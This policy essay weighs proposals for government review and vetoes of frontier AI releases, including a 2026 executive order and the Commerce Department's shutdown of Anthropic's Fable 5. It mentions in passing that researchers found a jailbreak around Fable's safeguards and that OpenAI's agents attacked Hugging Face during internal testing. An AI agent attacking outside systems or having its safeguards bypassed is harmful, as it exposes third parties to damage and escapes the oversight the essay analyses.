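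Suppose the law requires "meaningful human oversight" when Larch does research on its successor, and the developer has four people reviewing 2,000 of Larch's results a day. In an eight-hour day, each reviewer has less than a minute per result. If the standard counts every result that a person has approved, the developer reports 100% oversight. ARI would ask whether reviewers have time to check each result properly, and by that test the company has almost no oversight. ARI would also rely on figures an examiner can audit, such as the share of computing that goes to autonomous research, and treat developers' own estimates as supplements.

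The FRONTIER Act would let developers choose the risk thresholds in their own frameworks, subject to minimum requirements. Testing firms that wanted a licence would propose their own benchmarks and methods, and the Under Secretary would decide whether these were adequate. Fathom argues that competing verifiers will improve their methods faster than any statute could. That is probably true, but the verifiers would be competing for developers' business, and developers may not choose the one with the most demanding test.

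The Act's main standard also depends on estimates that nobody can make reliably. A developer's safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Suppose Larch would bring $20 billion in benefits and the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. If the verifier puts the chance of catastrophe at 1%, the expected loss is $10 billion and Larch passes, but at 3% the expected loss is $30 billion and it fails. No current test can distinguish a 1% chance from a 3% chance. Taken literally, the standard also lets a more useful model be more dangerous, so a model worth $200 billion could carry almost a 20% chance of the same catastrophe. The Under Secretary could limit this by regulation, but it would be better for Congress to set a maximum risk in the Act itself.

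Developers have to help write the tests because they know the most about their models, so the question is how much control that should give them. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that those who could benefit from weak oversight should advise on the rules but not write them, and points out that each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its own safety commitments. ARI would let developers' existing achievements inform the standard but not cap it. Khan would have the agency publish its methods, get outsiders to validate them, and keep the final say over the text.

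If the agency published every test task, developers could train their next models to pass. It could instead publish its test methods and scoring rules, and write new secret tasks for each model. It would then need its own staff who could write those tasks, even if private firms did all the testing.

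## Should governments be able to stop a model?

Even if an agency's tests show that a model is dangerous, the developer may plan to release it anyway. The European Commission can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. Congress has not given American agencies this power, and OpenAI and Anthropic, which both want binding rules, disagree about whether it should.

### Advice or a veto

OpenAI's blueprint would give CAISI only an advisory role and leave the final decision on release to developers. OpenAI wants developers to be able to release models in stages, and it prefers several sources of expertise to "a single institutional gatekeeper".

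Anthropic's framework describes ways for a government agency to "block or deter" unsafe models. The agency could act if it found any of four violations:

- The developer has not completed and published the required system cards, risk reports or independent evaluations.
- The evaluator was not sufficiently disinterested or qualified.
- The evaluator lacked the time or access for a sound evaluation.
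- The risk assessment or the independent evaluation found that the developer's models, "as deployed", pose a significant risk of catastrophe despite their safeguards.

| | OpenAI's blueprint | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Who evaluates | CAISI, before public release | A qualified outside evaluator, at regular intervals |
| Strongest measure | The developer must publish the findings and its response | A ban on releasing further models; in extreme cases, limits on models already in use |
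| Who decides | The developer | The agency, or a court if lawmakers prefer |
| If the evaluation is late | The developer may release without penalty | A missing evaluation is itself a violation |

Anthropic presents its measures as options for lawmakers to choose from. They could require the agency to go to court but let it act first when a catastrophe seems imminent, with the order lapsing after a set period unless a court upholds it. They could also start with mild measures and strengthen them later.

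### A biological risk two weeks before launch

Suppose a developer plans to release a model called Juniper on 15 June. On 1 June an evaluator reports that Juniper can guide people with little training through work on a dangerous pathogen, and that determined users can bypass its refusals. The developer thinks it can build a better filter but needs six weeks.

CAISI would be the evaluator under OpenAI's plan. The developer could lawfully release Juniper on 15 June with the filter unfinished, as long as it published CAISI's findings and its own response. OpenAI also wants federal agencies to stop using models that have not undergone a recognised safety evaluation. That ban would not affect Juniper, because it depends only on whether a model has been evaluated, not on the result.

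The deadline rule could make this worse. If CAISI's legal deadline was 10 June and it needed until 25 June to confirm its suspicions, the developer could launch before CAISI had any confirmed findings to publish. CAISI is badly placed to meet tight deadlines. Its budget is small, and it has had no permanent head since a director resigned after a few months, according to El Comercio's *Crece la preocupación por la seguridad de la IA en EE. UU*, which draws on the Associated Press. The government had dismissed the director before that within days.

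Under Anthropic's plan, the evaluator would probably be a private firm. It could publish its concerns, but its main task would be to review the developer's latest risk report, and Anthropic does not ask for an outside evaluation before each release. The agency would struggle to act before 15 June. If the developer's documents were in order and the evaluator were independent and had good access, the agency would have to rely on the ground about models "as deployed", and on 1 June only the developer's staff are using Juniper. A court might count this as deployment, because Anthropic also writes of models that a developer "deploys internally". But a few vetted employees using a monitored model would probably not pose a significant risk of a biological catastrophe.

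The launch itself would be the violation. From 15 June the agency could go to court, or restrict Juniper immediately if lawmakers had chosen that option. A developer that foresaw this would probably delay the launch, so the agency might not need to act. But if the developer published Juniper's weights at launch, an order on 16 June would be nearly useless.

Amodei's essay goes further than his company's framework on this point. As Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Amodei writes that the government should be able to stop a model if outside assessment finds that it poses unacceptable risks. Congress could close the gap by letting the agency act on planned releases as well as actual ones. It would also need to require evaluators to report a finding as serious as Juniper's to the agency immediately.

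### Paying for the harm afterwards

Most developers would presumably delay Juniper without a government order, because their staff would object to going ahead and a disaster would ruin the company. The reason to give governments a veto is to stop a developer that would go ahead anyway.

Lawsuits are a weak restraint on that developer because it cannot lose more than it has. If Juniper has a 1% chance of contributing to a catastrophe that costs $2 trillion, the expected damage is $20 billion. If the developer is worth $200 billion, its expected loss from lawsuits is at most 1% of that, or $2 billion. If the launch would bring in $5 billion, the developer expects to gain by going ahead, while everyone else bears an expected loss of at least $18 billion.

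Even this assumes that the victims can prove their case. They would have to show how much Juniper contributed, and the person who made the pathogen may have used several models, a library and a university course. A court award also would not reverse an epidemic.

Disclosure works earlier, since a bad report on 1 June might deter customers or investors before the launch. But a report that a model helps with pathogens will attract the people who most want that help. It could also show them where to look, so evaluators leave out the details the public would need to judge how serious the risk is.

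Both tools work much better for harms that happen often and that a developer can afford to pay for. A veto's benefits outweigh its drawbacks only for harms that don't meet those conditions, which is a good reason to limit it to a few catastrophic risks, as Anthropic does.

### What does a mistaken veto cost?

Serious dangers are probably rare among new models, so many of the models that even a good evaluator blocks would be safe. Suppose 10 of 200 models are seriously dangerous, and an evaluator blocks 90% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the safe ones. It would block 9 dangerous models and 19 safe ones, so about two thirds of the blocked models would be safe.

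That may still be worthwhile if the blocks are short. If each mistaken block lasts a month and costs $500 million, the 19 mistakes cost $9.5 billion, or a little over $1 billion for each dangerous model caught. The veto pays for itself if an average dangerous model has more than about a 0.1% chance of causing a trillion-dollar catastrophe, assuming the block prevents it. If each mistaken block lasts a year, the cost rises twelvefold and the chance would have to exceed about 1.3%. These figures are invented, but they show why the length of a block matters about as much as the evaluator's accuracy.

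Officials may also block a model for reasons that have nothing to do with safety. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, warns that a government able to block a laboratory's revenue can extract concessions. Officials could set a reasonable condition about testing, then add one about what the model may say. This risk is greatest where officials can use their own judgement and nobody else sees their reasons. Anthropic proposes limits on the agency's discretion to reduce it.

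A veto over public release also misses some of the most serious risks, which come from developers' internal use of their models. OpenAI's agents, for example, attacked Hugging Face during internal testing. While a regulator holds a model back, its developer can still use it for research, and may rely on it more because customers can't have it. OpenAI would address internal use through periodic assessments that inform policymakers. Anthropic's risk reports would also cover internal use, and Amodei's proposed waiting period would restrict it directly.

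A government order cannot recall weights that are already public. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. The developer's own computers are such a chokepoint before publication, which is a reason to review a model more strictly when its developer plans to publish the weights. But an American review would not bind Moonshot or Alibaba, so it could delay a dangerous open model but not prevent one.

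### What the FAA did with Boeing

Amodei's comparison with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) suggests a mature system in which experts approve a product and can ground it if they turn out to be wrong. The FAA certifies the design of a new airliner, then the manufacturer's ability to build copies of it, and then each aircraft. A failure that would destroy the aircraft must be expected to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours.

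Engineers calculate that figure from the failure rates of an aircraft's parts, because by the rule of three, demonstrating it in flight would take about three billion hours without a failure. If two independent sensors each fail once in 100,000 hours, both should fail in the same hour only about once in 10 billion hours. No one can do this calculation for Juniper, because its abilities do not come from separate parts with known failure rates, and one clever prompt might defeat its refusals and its filter together.

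Certification can fail even when standards are settled, as it did with Boeing's 737 MAX. The FAA does not have enough staff to check everything, so it authorises some of a manufacturer's employees to approve work on its behalf. Boeing's employees did much of this approval work on the MAX. The aircraft's new software, MCAS, could push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. The software relied on one sensor at a time, and Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise a malfunction and correct it within seconds.

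During development Boeing made MCAS about four times as powerful, and key FAA engineers did not learn of the change. Boeing later admitted in a settlement with the Justice Department that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the system. Faulty sensor readings set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people.

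An AI regulator with a veto could make all of these mistakes. It would depend on developers for information and would be tempted to let their employees do the checking. A developer might also change a model after its evaluation, as Boeing changed MCAS. OpenAI's proposal to set thresholds for re-evaluating later versions addresses this, but only if the developer reports the changes honestly. Delegation was a reasonable response to a shortage of staff, and an AI agency would need it too, but its own engineers would have to recheck any assumption that could lead to a disaster if it were wrong.

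Aviation also moves far more slowly than AI development. The FAA took about five years to certify the MAX, a modification of an existing aircraft. A frontier developer may release several models in one year, so a model could be surpassed before even a five-month review ended. Evaluators also have no agreed equivalent of aviation's standard of one failure in a billion hours, and experts disagree about how to measure some of the dangers.

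Grounding aircraft translates to AI much better than certifying them does. The FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX three days after the second crash, later than most other regulators, and kept it grounded for 20 months while Boeing changed the software. A government can similarly stop a model that runs only on its developer's servers, because the developer can switch it off within hours. The US government did this to Anthropic in June 2026, without a law written for the purpose.

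### Voluntary review, then an order

President Trump signed an executive order on frontier models, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June 2026. A database entry gives the date as 5 June, presumably when the government published the order. The White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026).

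The order told the National Security Agency (NSA) to decide, using classified tests of hacking ability, which models count as "covered frontier models". Agencies were to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. Developers and officials would choose those partners together. The order states that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence or permit for releasing AI models. According to a commentary on the legal site Just Security, the president could not lawfully have created one without statutory authority.

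Juniper might have escaped this review altogether. Its danger is biological, and the order defines covered models by their hacking ability.

Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had released the models three days earlier. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that it switched both models off for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality. The company reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*.

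The two sides agree that researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a way round Fable's safeguards, but they disagree about how much this mattered. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, has put the government's case. According to Rozenshtein's summary, Sacks said that the jailbreak could have helped someone operate a cyber weapon and that Anthropic refused a request to fix it or withdraw the model. An unnamed White House official told Politico that the order was "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

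Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models, including some from competitors, could find the same software flaws. Only one flaw came with a demonstration of how to exploit it, and every model Anthropic tested could reproduce that demonstration. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made a similar argument in an open letter. The government has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot fully settle the matter, but the public evidence favours Anthropic's view of how serious the flaw was.

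The order led Anthropic to train a new filter. Anthropic says the filter blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also refuses more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Commerce allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day. According to DW, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in a letter that Anthropic had agreed to detect security risks, cooperate on protocols for future models and report malicious activity, and that the department could reimpose the restrictions.

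### Is using a chatbot an export?

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company, without public notice, that it needs a licence to export something. Officials had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Rozenshtein, a law professor, thought the authority plausible on its face but noted that nobody had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model before.

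The legal difficulty is that when a user in Paris sends a question and receives an answer, the weights stay on servers that Anthropic controls. Under the export regulations, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export to that person's country. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user sees neither the weights nor the source code, and that the department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

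Commerce could answer that a foreign laboratory can copy much of a model's ability by asking it huge numbers of questions and training on the answers. According to the essay, this is unconvincing because the department does not treat the mere possibility of extracting technology as a release. The letter also cited a rule about military intelligence in countries including Russia and China, but the letter applied to foreigners of every nationality. A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenges the order on similar grounds.

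The tool was also a poor fit for the problem. If a jailbreak could help an attacker break into a power station, an American attacker would be just as dangerous as a foreign one. The order applied to everyone only because Anthropic could not tell American users from foreign ones. Rozenshtein adds that controls on foreign staff could bar some of the researchers needed to fix the flaw from working on it.

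### Licensing without a licence

Two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that about 20 companies could use it and that the government had approved them. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that the company had shared the list of participants with the government. OpenAI accepted the limits as the fastest route to a wider release, but wrote that this process should not become "the long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from users and cyber defenders. The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July.

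Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an article on the legal site Lawfare, and makes the case at length in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Conner argues that no single step created a licence, but that together the steps let the president decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it. Conner also doubts that OpenAI agreed to the request freely, because it had seen what happened to Anthropic. The centre is a progressive think tank, but the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation makes a similar complaint. Its *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes the order as establishing an involuntary system of prior approval.

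The government says the framework is voluntary and can cite the executive order's wording. *License to model* (2026), an analysis by the law firm HSF Kramer, reports that officials say they aim to balance American leadership in AI against threats to cybersecurity and infrastructure. On this view, Commerce restricted Anthropic's models over a particular flaw, and OpenAI chose to cooperate. No published rule requires the next developer to cooperate.

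The government is right about the framework's text, and Conner is mostly right about how the system works. Anthropic did need a licence to serve Fable and Mythos to foreigners. Lutnick wrote afterwards that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards*. That example puts pressure on other developers, who can accept a two-week limited launch at a time they help to choose or risk an abrupt shutdown like Anthropic's, which lasted nearly three weeks. Most would accept the limited launch.

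An ordinary licensing system would have an application, a standard, a deadline and an appeal, but developers have had little of that here. The administration finished the framework in August and has not released it. It later declined to give key documents to the Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit that had sued for them, despite an agreement in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the large companies have read the rules while open-source developers were mostly left out. Some of what is known comes from leaks. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) found that the framework explicitly does not restrict open models after their release.

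The secrecy makes suspicions of abuse hard to disprove. Conner describes hypothetical cases in which a government gives a new model to only one political party before an election, or holds back a company that competes with the president's family investments. The government's hostility towards Anthropic was real. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk in March, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export order. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. The security concern may have been sincere, but that would be much easier to show if officials had published their criteria and evidence.

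The shutdown also gave foreign customers a reason to look elsewhere. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that President Macron of France warned at the G7 summit in June that an American off switch would hurt both the economies that rely on American AI and the companies that sell it. Chinese open-weight models are cheaper, and Washington cannot turn them off. If officials use the off switch unpredictably, users could therefore move to models that the United States cannot control.

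### Writing the power into law

Anthropic responded to the order by repeating that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Conner, a critic of the administration, also thinks Congress may need to let the executive restrict models temporarily. The more useful disagreement is about how to limit this power.

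A government can publish thresholds without revealing its secrets. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, gives the example of encryption. For decades, export rules have publicly stated the key length above which controls apply, while the government's codebreaking methods have stayed classified. An AI rule could likewise list the abilities that lead to a review and keep the test questions secret. Such a list is harder to write for AI, because "can carry out a cyberattack without help" is much vaguer than a key length in bits.

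The Atlantic Council proposes that the Commerce Department restrict a model only on a written finding from CAISI. The government would send its finding of broad, continuing harm to congressional committees within 48 hours, and an emergency order would expire after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence. The proposal separates the people who judge the model from those who punish the company, though both would still work for the Commerce Secretary.

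The requirement of continuing harm would make the power useless for Juniper, which will not have harmed anyone by 1 June. To stop a model before release, the government would have to be able to act on the evaluator's evidence of a credible risk. A sensible statute could allow one 30-day hold on that evidence and require a court order for anything longer. A hold imposed on 1 June would delay Juniper by 16 days, to 1 July. The developer would need until mid-July to finish its filter, so the government would have to persuade a judge that two more weeks were justified. If the finding was wrong, the developer would lose 16 days of sales. Congress could reasonably allow a longer hold for a model whose weights the developer planned to publish, since nobody could correct a mistake later. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, suggests building free-speech protections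 into any system that licenses weights, because it is unclear whether courts will treat weights as speech.

The Atlantic Council also warns that companies may stop sharing information with CAISI if it can lead to a shutdown. A developer that invited an evaluator to test Juniper would face a hold, while a rival with an equally dangerous model and no evaluator would launch on time. The council suggests that the thresholds for review should not depend on what firms volunteer. Congress could go further and require evaluations for every developer above the threshold, so that no company could avoid a hold by skipping the evaluation.
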